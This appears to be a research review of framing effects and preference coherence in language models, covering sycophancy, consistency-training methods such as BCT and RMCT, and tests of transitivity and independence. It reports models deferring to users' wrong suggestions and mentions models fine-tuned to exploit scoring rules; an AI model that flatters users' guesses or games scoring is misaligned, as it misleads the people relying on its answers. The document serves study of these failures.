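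In terms of lotteries, the assumption is that $L(p_{\text{clean}}) = L(p_{\text{wrapped}})$. But the probabilities in a lottery depend on what the agent knows. If a user who often gets such questions right suggests option B, B becomes more likely to be correct. The two prompts then offer different lotteries, so an agent that switches to B violates neither description invariance nor the axioms.

### Recognising that two descriptions match

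Philosophers and psychologists disagree about when two descriptions pose the same problem to a person. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, starts with an agent who knows everything and rates the oratory of Cicero and Tully equally because both names belong to the same man. A history student who does not know this might admire the speeches he has read under one name and not those under the other, but his ratings would still be coherent.

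Not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same thing does not always justify evaluating them differently. Fisher imagines a shopper who tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If she would rate its fit higher when the assistant calls it "the Givenchy one", she violates invariance, because the name adds nothing to what she learned about the fit by wearing the dress. On Fisher's account, an agent may evaluate two descriptions differently only if she thinks they might refer to things with different properties, and those properties would justify different evaluations.

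It can be hard to tell whether people in an experiment recognise two descriptions as equivalent. They rate a basketball player higher if he "made 40% of his shots" than if he "missed 60%". If they take the numbers to mean at least 40% made and at least 60% missed, the first player could be better. Some researchers read the disease problem the same way, with "200 people will be saved" meaning at least 200.

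Tversky and Kahneman proposed that two descriptions pose the same problem if the decision-maker would say so on reflection. Fisher is not convinced, because seeing both versions together might change how a person reads each of them. Asking a language model whether two wordings are equivalent raises the same difficulty, since the model may have read either wording differently when it saw it alone.

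People are also less committed to invariance than Kahneman and Tversky suggested. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky gave only anecdotes as evidence that people want to be consistent. In Deborah Frisch's two 1993 experiments, 69% and 47% of those who changed their answer between versions of the disease problem said that both versions should be treated the same. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants who changed their answer tended to rate doing so as reasonable, and reading arguments for and against invariance barely affected their view.

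### Information in the choice of words

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as "half full" and "half empty" do. They are information equivalent only if a listener would infer the same things whichever one the speaker chose. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a speaker's choice of "half empty" is evidence that the glass was once full.

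Listeners use this evidence. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup", participants were more likely to hand over the one that had been full.

A 2017 study of the basketball example by Leong and colleagues suggests that such inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. One group read about either the shots a player made or the shots the player missed, then estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates. Another group saw the player's full record of made and missed shots, along with an estimate from someone in the first group. They rated the player higher when the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, although they had never seen the framed description. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot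 about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller framing effect.

Fisher accommodates these results by adding context to her principle. An agent may respond differently to two descriptions of the same performance if she reasonably suspects that the surrounding facts differ, such as how well other players shoot. A language model learns from text in which people chose their words for reasons, so it could have learned how wording relates to the surrounding facts. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to rate a treatment higher when a doctor writes that 85% of patients survive rather than that 15% die.

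This defence does not obviously extend to the disease problem. Each version of that problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so the wording would have to reveal something that favours one of them, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no study that shows this. They rely instead on incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent considers one quality between two and three times as important as another, but has no exact ratio. An option that scores 5 on both qualities is worse than one that scores 4 on the more important quality and 7.5 on the other if the ratio is 2 (15 against 15.5), but better if the ratio is 3 (20 against 19.5). The agent's values do not settle the choice, so neither answer is a mistake, and it does no harm if the wording influences which one the agent picks.

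On this view, much of the case for description invariance depends on completeness, an axiom that many theorists already reject. But McKenzie and colleagues concede that individually harmless answers can together leave a person worse off, as in Kahneman and Tversky's paired gambles.

### Can a framing effect be rational when the agent knows better?

Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, defends some framing effects even when the agent knows that both descriptions fit the same outcome. For example, Shakespeare's Macbeth prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, even though he knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be appropriate, because each description brings out real reasons that the other leaves in the background.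 He does not extend this defense to the disease problem, whose wordings he treats as simply prompting a response.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that these preferences carry an unstated "other things being equal". Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Likewise, Macbeth can prefer duty to murder in general, but he must still reach one verdict about the particular act, whatever it is called. Lau accepts that framing sometimes affects what is rational to do. For example, a project might succeed only if a person believes that her ability can grow. But then she is choosing the project together with that belief, which is a different option from the project alone, so preferences still need not depend on descriptions.

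Fisher objects that Bermúdez wants to weaken the principle partly to fit how people behave, even though it is not yet clear that people systematically violate it. The positions differ on what counts against an agent whose answer changes with the description.

| Position | The change is a failure of rationality if |
|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | The agent would agree, on reflection, that the problems are the same |
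| Fisher | No difference that the agent thinks possible, in the options or their context, would justify the change |
| McKenzie and colleagues | The descriptions carry the same relevant information, and the agent's values make one option best |
| Bermúdez | The descriptions only prompt different responses, without bringing out different reasons |
| Lau | The full outcome is the same, including any attitude the agent adopts along with it |

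All of these positions need a way to decide when two options count as the same. If a theorist divides options too finely, every set of choices becomes consistent. Take the storage model that prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. If "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different options, and likewise for B and C, then no option appears in more than one comparison, so there is no cycle and transitivity holds trivially. The model still pays the broker $15 to end up where it started. Fisher's criterion would rule out this defence, because the supplier that the company turned down makes no difference to the service it receives.

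Dividing options too coarsely erases differences that matter. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of Violin Concerto No. 1, then corrects itself when the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name. If a trainer treated everything the user adds as wrapping, the conversations with and without the note would count as the same problem. BCT would then use the original answer as the target and teach the model to keep saying Tchaikovsky.

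### Do models still follow correct cues?

A user's suggestion falls between the dress label and the reference note because it is sometimes right. An ideal model would resist wrong suggestions and keep following correct ones, a property called selectivity. The papers that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT measured only resistance to wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested both in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each of the four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt opened with a suggested answer, which was correct in 239 cases. They wrote down 27 predictions before running the relevant experiments, and 14 held.

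All four methods worked in the usual sense that they made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Before this training, Gemma switched to the suggested wrong answer on 49% of the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion. This rate fell to 9–26%, depending on the method. For Llama, it fell from 56% to 4–35%. Other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer, lost less of their influence, and BCT did not reduce their average effect on Llama.

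To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model, given no cue, answered wrongly both before and after training. They then added a cue suggesting either the correct option or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion came before the answer options.

| Model | Training | Correct suggestion, before → after | Wrong suggestion, before → after |
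|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma | ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma | AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma | RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama | BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama | ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama | AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama | RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, and the two drops never differed by more than 7 percentage points. But the untrained models had followed correct suggestions only 2–10 points more often than wrong ones, so the tendency to agree that training removed was already almost indiscriminate.

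Gemma after RMCT is a partial exception, following 11% of correct suggestions and 4% of wrong ones. Its odds of following a correct suggestion rose from about 1.2 times to about 3 times its odds of following a wrong one. This is not much use in practice, because the model now rejected almost every suggestion, including 89% of the correct ones.

Gupta and colleagues predicted that every method would make models follow correct suggestions less, and this happened in every training run. They decided to compare this drop with the drop for wrong suggestions only after seeing results, so the comparison is more exploratory, though it holds up across several ways of measuring it. Averaged over all cue positions, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.6 because wrong suggestions had lost so little influence. The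 researchers would have called a method selective if the ratio were at most 0.5.

The training targets help explain this. When the suggestion was correct, Gemma's own clean answer disagreed with it in 144 of the 239 cases, and in those cases BCT trained the model to reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. The other three methods have no written target, but ignoring the suggestion also minimises their losses.

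### The position of the cue

Gupta and colleagues then moved the suggestion to other places in the prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions at three positions, as a share of the untrained model's rate. Negative numbers mean the trained model followed wrong suggestions more often than the untrained model did.

| Model | Training | Before the question | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
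|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | BCT | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma | ACT | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma | AttCT | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma | RMCT | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama | BCT | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama | ACT | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama | AttCT | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama | RMCT | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

A suggestion means the same thing at the start and end of a prompt, so a model that had learned to discount unsupported opinions would resist it in both places. Most of these models did not, so they had learned something narrower. The gap is not explained by suggestions near the end being stronger to begin with. Among suggestions of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

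RMCT on Llama is the clear exception, so the prediction of a large drop for every method failed. RMCT on Gemma also looks like an exception, but the model had become biased toward D, which it chose on 54% of the clean test questions. This made it appear to resist any suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that excludes most of this effect, the reductions after the options and at the end fell to 18% and 10%, no better than BCT's.

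Training on suggestions in all four positions, as Chua and colleagues' original recipe does, largely fixed the problem on Gemma, where BCT's reduction at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93%. On Llama, the reduction rose to 55% at the end of the prompt but fell from 72% to 38% at the start.

### The attention heads that carry cues

The same researchers had earlier identified a small set of attention heads through which cues affect the answer. Some of these heads attend to the suggested option when the model is about to answer, and others pass the effect on to the output. If training had dismantled this circuit, the remaining errors would have to arise some other way.

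In cases where a trained model still followed a wrong cue, Gupta and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In the untrained models, it corrected 82% of the errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama. The cues that still worked after training therefore worked through the same heads as before.

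The researchers also copied attention weights from trained models into untrained ones, a few layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks of layers before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce how much of the cue reaches the heads. For BCT on Llama, copying the later layers reproduced a quarter of the improvement. This test could not locate the effect of RMCT, because RMCT also changes other weights.

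Leaving the circuit in place might make the improvement easy to undo. After a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, every trained model followed cues more often, but so did the untrained models (Gemma's rate rose from 49% to 59%). After subtracting this general increase, the researchers found no clear sign that the effects of consistency training were especially fragile.

### Training targets that depend on whether the cue is right

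If a model ignores correct suggestions because its targets do, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds with BCT. Bayes-BCT treats the suggestion as evidence from someone who is right with probability $r$. Let $\pi_0(b \mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives the suggested answer $b$ on the clean prompt $c$, and let $K$ be the number of options. The target is $b$ with probability

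$$\frac{\pi_0(b \mid c)\,r}{\pi_0(b \mid c)\,r + \left(1 - \pi_0(b \mid c)\right)\frac{1-r}{K-1}}.$$

With four options and $r = 0.8$, a suggestion would raise an answer's probability from 20% to 75%. The other kind, gold-gated BCT, uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer if that answer is correct, replaces a wrong answer with the suggestion if the suggestion is correct, and otherwise drops the question.

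The table shows the results for Gemma, averaged over cue positions. It includes a version of BCT that trains only on the response and the control that trains on the same answers without any cue.

| Training | Drop in following wrong suggestions | Drop in following correct suggestions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.8$ | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
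| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| BCT with varied positions | 53.4 | 66.8 | 1.25 |
| Response-only BCT | 56.5 | 65.2 | 1.15 |
| Self-training control | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.05 |

None came close to a ratio of 0.5. The new targets mostly weakened the training, so models kept more of their response to both correct and wrong suggestions. On Llama, neither target clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

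Bayes-BCT was unlikely to teach models to separate correct suggestions from wrong ones, because it boosts both equally. Only the model's own doubts about an answer can lead it to treat them differently. Gold-gated BCT is a fairer test, since every target is correct. But the paper's figures imply that the model gave up its own answer for a better one in only about 144 of some 690 remaining Gemma examples. A larger and more balanced set might work better. Gupta and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with suggestions that were correct half the time, and that the trained models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

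The study used only two small models that answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. When the researchers reran RMCT in its original setting, it reduced the rate of switching to the cued answer from 65% to 36%, compared with about 14% in its developers' logs. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the lack of selectivity, which appeared with every method. There is some evidence of this lack of selectivity in larger models too. Tang and Khanna (2026), whom Gupta and colleagues cite, trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

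### Resistance to valid corrections

Training a model to resist persuasion has a similar drawback. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, collected pairs of alternative replies, and marked which reply in each pair led to more correct answers. They then trained models to prefer the better replies, using only examples of resisting a wrong answer, only examples of accepting a correct one, or an equal mix. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B.

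| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The resist-only model would score best on a test that measured only resistance, because it adopted the least misinformation and hardly changed its answers. Its initial answers were also much less accurate, though this varied widely between training runs. On a test in which half the challenges were correct, it resisted too many of them. Balanced training did best on that test, raising average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. The balanced models tended to switch when the proposed answer was more plausible to them than their own, and the other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. Their selectivity thus came from comparing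 the two answers, which training a model to ignore the suggestion does not reward.

Ma and colleagues found the same problem when the correction came with evidence. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. This succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence for the correction, in at least one of the two ways they presented it. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, the rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 points and the rate of correcting errors fell by 54. But on a dataset of obscure facts, the same model gave in less and corrected itself more. Training on both skills together helped, but failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

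The researchers introduced the same passage either as "a reference note" or with the words "I think". Before any training, all four models corrected fewer errors when the passage appeared as the user's opinion, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 60% to 45%. This apparent framing effect may not violate invariance by Fisher's criterion, because a reference work is usually more reliable than a user's recollection. It would violate invariance if the model could check the passage for itself and the label added no information.

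Resisting users' opinions and learning from reliable sources also seem hard to separate in models that receive no further training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable endorses it. Models that defer more to users also defer more to reliable sources, and instructions meant to reduce sycophancy tend to reduce both kinds of deference.

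### How much evidence is a user's guess?

The suggestions that Gupta and colleagues used in training were bare guesses that named the right answer 20% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. They were weak evidence, so a model lost little by ignoring them, and learning to do so was the right response to that training data. The model failed to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones partly because nothing in the suggestions indicated which were correct.

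Models without consistency training also give users' guesses too much weight. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence and compares the resulting change in the model's belief with the change that probability theory requires. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research of this kind that found models shift too far towards users' beliefs. Some reduction in deference is therefore an improvement, even though it leads the model to reject some correct suggestions.

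The right size for the reduction depends on who makes the suggestion. Suppose a model gives option B a 20% chance of being correct out of four options. Under the Bayes-BCT formula, a suggestion of B leaves this at 20% if the person guesses at random, but raises it to 53% if the person is right 60% of the time. Users who correct a model about their own work or town may well be that reliable. But if they phrase the correction exactly as a guesser would, a model that learned from random suggestions would ignore it too.

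The reply does not apply to Ma and colleagues' results, because their models became less responsive to passages that supported the right answer. For bare suggestions, a better test would keep the question and the suggested answer fixed and vary the user's track record given in the prompt. A model that weighs evidence should follow a reliable user more often than an unreliable one, while a model that has only learned to discount suggestions would treat both alike.

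## Do framing effects and axiom violations occur together in current models?

An agent can make the same choices however the options are framed and still be incoherent, like the storage buyer with circular preferences. It can also be coherent within each frame but choose differently between frames. Most research on how often either happens in real models has used models that had no consistency training.

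A language model's choices vary from one sample to the next, so a researcher has to decide what transitivity means for a model that picks A over B only 80% of the time. Three definitions are common.

- Weak transitivity: if the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. One ranking then fits its majority choices.
- Strong transitivity: under the same conditions, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes the more lopsided of the other two choices.
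- Mixture: the probabilities could arise if the model drew a transitive ranking at random before each choice.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

### Transitivity in choices between gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from earlier experiments with people. One set has five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step adds 1/24 to the chance and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores such a small difference in probability will choose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair, but may choose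 the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, so that their choices form a cycle.

The models chose between every pair in both orders and in six display formats, which differed in how the prize was written and whether the chance was a fraction or a percentage. Song and colleagues tested each format separately for weak transitivity and for a mixture. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and report only 11 violations, all in versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions.

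This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because the researchers pooled the two presentation orders before testing. In the pooled data, a model that always picked the first gamble would pick each gamble in every pair half the time, which satisfies both definitions.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve newer models to choose between investment portfolios, answering with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C at least 95.7% of the time for eleven of the models, and 85.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its results table includes the 0.857.) Every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and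 a lower risk than the alternative.

Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios. Nine of the twelve models put almost all their probability on one of the two answer letters, where an unbiased model would split it evenly. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a close choice between different ones. To remove the effect, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing transitivity. Their scores therefore describe a model's averaged choices, and a user who asks only once could see less consistent choices.

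### Irrelevant alternatives and the independence axiom

Apart from the test with identical portfolios, the models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the relative odds of choosing between two options to stay the same when a third is added to the menu. This is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing the same third lottery into both options.

An agent can satisfy either condition without the other. The model with the Allais pattern scores each lottery independently of what else is available, so a new option would not change how it compares the first two, but it still violates the independence axiom. Conversely, suppose a second model picks A over B 75% of the time, and 90% of the time when a worse option C is added. Adding C triples the odds of picking A over B, from 3:1 to 9:1, but the model favours A in both cases, and its majority choices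 could come from a single utility function.

Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the originals and scored the change in odds as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means no change, and tripling the odds gives 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models were therefore sensitive to an option they had no reason to choose, though the authors report that the order of preference was much more stable than its strength.

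The paper's experiments never mix the portfolios with a third lottery, so they don't test the Allais pattern. Its tests of completeness and continuity also differ from the von Neumann-Morgenstern versions. The completeness score is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters, and the continuity test checks for a point of indifference as a portfolio's return and risk change gradually.

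### All four axioms, with and without reasoning

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the full set of axioms. It includes questions for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and reports the share of decisions that complied. Some tasks gave the model a clear goal, while others left it to apply its own preferences. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across several model families and sizes. Neither Song and colleagues nor Buchanan and Foster allowed reasoning, so their results may understate how coherent the models they tested can be.

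The explicit goals complicate this result, because a model that calculates expected payouts can satisfy all four axioms on money gambles without having any preferences of its own. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to calculate expected payouts even without instructions. Qwen3-4B, for example, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected payout was higher. It showed little sign of the distorted probability weights that produce the Allais pattern in people.

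The same model complied well on the battery of gambles but was less coherent outside that format. Tak and colleagues asked it to state buying and selling prices for the same objects, described in the same way. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The human pattern mostly prevents trades, but the reverse exposes a model to a money pump. If a model would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8, a trader could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, gaining $2 each time.

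Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions such as fear, either with a prompt that described the model as feeling them or by adding a vector to its activations. When the prompt described fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Anger made it take gambles worth less than the sure amount. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so its choices were probably fairly consistent within each emotional state but very different between states. This may not violate description invariance, because a prompt that tells a model it is afraid can reasonably be read as an instruction to act afraid.

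### Rankings of moral wrongs

Models' choices are less reliably transitive when the options cannot be reduced to numbers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They wrote out all 21 pairings at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They turned reasoning off and read each model's probabilities for its first token.

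Only 36 of the 60 sets satisfied weak transitivity, and the model followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets.

The result changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the six severity levels and both orders. Four of the five models now satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture definition. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), averaging produced a ranking that matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

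The gamble studies also averaged before testing transitivity, but the distortion is probably smaller because they averaged only over repeated versions of the same choice, whereas Wasson and colleagues combined different vignettes. Even so, the average can be transitive when the choices in each order are intransitive.

### Gain and loss wordings

The largest framing effects appear when models give advice about risky decisions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. For instance, a person is considering a treatment or an investment, and the prompt gives either a 60% chance of a favourable outcome or a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain", and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

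The recommendation changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. Reversals from yes to no were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. The models also rated the risk 0.285 points higher on average under the loss wording. This difference was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%.

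These changes are milder than those in the disease problem, where many people switch from one option to the other. An agent that is nearly undecided might change from "uncertain" to "no" for a small reason. But someone who asks whether to have an operation could still receive different advice depending on how a doctor stated the odds.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether their templates caused the effect by rewriting 32 scenarios as conversational requests, keeping the gain or loss wording, and running three models three times on each version. They also tried two remedies. One stated both probabilities in every prompt, and the other told the model to identify the complementary probabilities and base its answer on them.

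| Prompt | Recommendation changed with the frame | Extra risk under the loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 36.8% | 0.363 |
| Conversational paraphrase | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |
| Instruction to look past the wording | 22.8% | 0.154 |

The average effect on risk ratings was the same in the templates and the paraphrases. A paraphrase of "a 40% chance of not succeeding" usually still emphasises failure, so a model with a large gain-loss effect can score perfectly on paraphrase consistency if the researcher compares loss wordings only with other loss wordings.

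Stating both probabilities worked much better than the instruction and reduced changes in the recommendations to about the level of ordinary randomness. When a model received the same conversational prompt more than once, its recommendations disagreed 7.1% of the time. The remedy resembles Kahneman and Tversky's standard form, except that someone other than the model rewrites the prompt. Stating both probabilities makes the advice more consistent, but not necessarily better.

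In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of framing on nine open models. Their questions suggest an answer by naming it. For example, after reading about someone who wants to sue a company, a model might be asked "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" or a version that names consumer law instead. Some versions add a fact selected to make the named answer seem more plausible. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every version correctly. Kim and colleagues report that models with high average accuracy could score close to zero by this standard.

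The strict standard explains part of that gap. Each case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would answer all 54 correctly in only about 6% of cases. Some versions are also different questions. Answering yes to the first question above requires answering no to the second, so the benchmark partly measures whether answers to different questions are consistent.

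Another problem with classic experiments is that models have been trained on descriptions of them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120B the disease problem and a version with the same structure about fictional logistics failures. The framing effect depended on the prompt naming the experiment, and when the prompt did name it, the effect was larger in the fictional version. A model that shows the human pattern on the disease problem may be producing the result the prompt suggests the experimenter wants. This finding is about one model, and the effects in Zhang and colleagues' new scenarios are harder to explain this way.

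### One noisy ranking or several

A model whose answers form a cycle could have one ranking and apply it with random errors, have several rankings, or have no preference at all. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main evidence for a single ranking, which comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They gave models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a utility function to each model, allowing for random error in every judgement. The fit improved steadily as models became larger, which suggests that inconsistency is noise that gradually decreases with model size.

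Chawla and colleagues, who propose a mixture of rankings, tested whether the choices of seven open-weight models satisfy strong transitivity. They should if a model has one ranking and the same kind of random error affects every item. The models compared 50 jokes by humour, 50 people by who should be sacrificed in a car accident, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. In nearly every task, the models violated strong transitivity by more than sampling error could explain, even within a single prompt and presentation order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

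A model could fail this test and still have a single ranking. If it judged A and B steadily but C erratically, it might pick A over B 92% of the time, B over C 58% and A over C 65%. These choices fail strong transitivity, but the majority choice in each pair follows the order A, B, C. Thurstonian models, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can allow for this by giving some items more noise than others. They could not explain the athlete example, however, because its majority choices form a cycle.

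Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model seemed to draw on. For the accident dilemmas, they estimated one for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They suggest that a model inherits several value systems from the many people who wrote its training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 also seemed to draw on about four rankings for half-lives, which have a correct order. The extra rankings for half-lives probably reflect different ways of guessing.

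Two other studies cast doubt on whether forced choices reveal preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving people from different countries. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. If the model is indifferent, its forced choices may depend on trivial associations with the countries' names, and a cycle in those choices would not lead it to pay to swap one option for another. But a model might also choose the neutral option because its developers trained it not to rank nationalities, whatever it would otherwise prefer.

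Ajayi and colleagues (2026) edited the options instead. A model that picks A over B should also pick a version of A with more of whatever made it attractive. According to Graham and colleagues, models at every level of capability often failed to do so. Indifference does not explain this well, since even a small improvement should settle a tie. Incomplete preferences might explain it, just as a slightly higher salary in law may not settle someone's choice between law and music. Buchanan and Foster's models, by contrast, never favoured a portfolio with both lower return and higher risk. The difference may come from the task, because a portfolio with higher return and lower risk is easy to recognise as better, and a slightly better moral outcome may not be.

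### Variation within and across framings

A researcher has to repeat each wording as well as change it to find out how much of a model's inconsistency is due to framing. Graham and colleagues did this with 20 mostly factual questions, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive. They asked each question in a neutral version and in two versions with a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Each model answered every version 20 times, and another model sorted each model's 60 answers to a question into groups that contradicted each other.

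Let $G$ be the group an answer belongs to and $V$ the version of the question. The total spread of answers splits into two parts:

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V).$$

$H(G)$, the entropy of the groups, is the total spread of the answers, and it is zero if they are all compatible. $H(G \mid V)$ is the average spread within one version, and $I(G;V)$ is the additional spread associated with changing the version. A model that always says yes to two versions and no to the third has a total spread of 0.64, all due to framing. A model that says yes to each version two-thirds of the time has the same total spread, all due to chance.

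Graham and colleagues tested 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave compatible answers to all 60 prompts on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and their average total spread was below 0.08, so the models were stable whether the wording changed or stayed the same. Models the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code or on exploiting scoring rules had total spreads of 0.54 and 0.64, and most of their variation was among answers to the same wording.

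The advice study found the opposite pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' conversational prompts, recommendations disagreed 34.3% of the time across frames but only 7.1% within one. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini. It rarely contradicted itself on the factual questions, but it changed its advice with the frame in 63.3% of cases, more than any other model Zhang and colleagues tested. A threat does not change whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and the model can probably answer that question correctly. Whether someone should accept a 40% risk has no single correct answer, so the wording can influence the choice more.

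Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Low spread on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose consistently between lotteries, where it may be close to indifferent.

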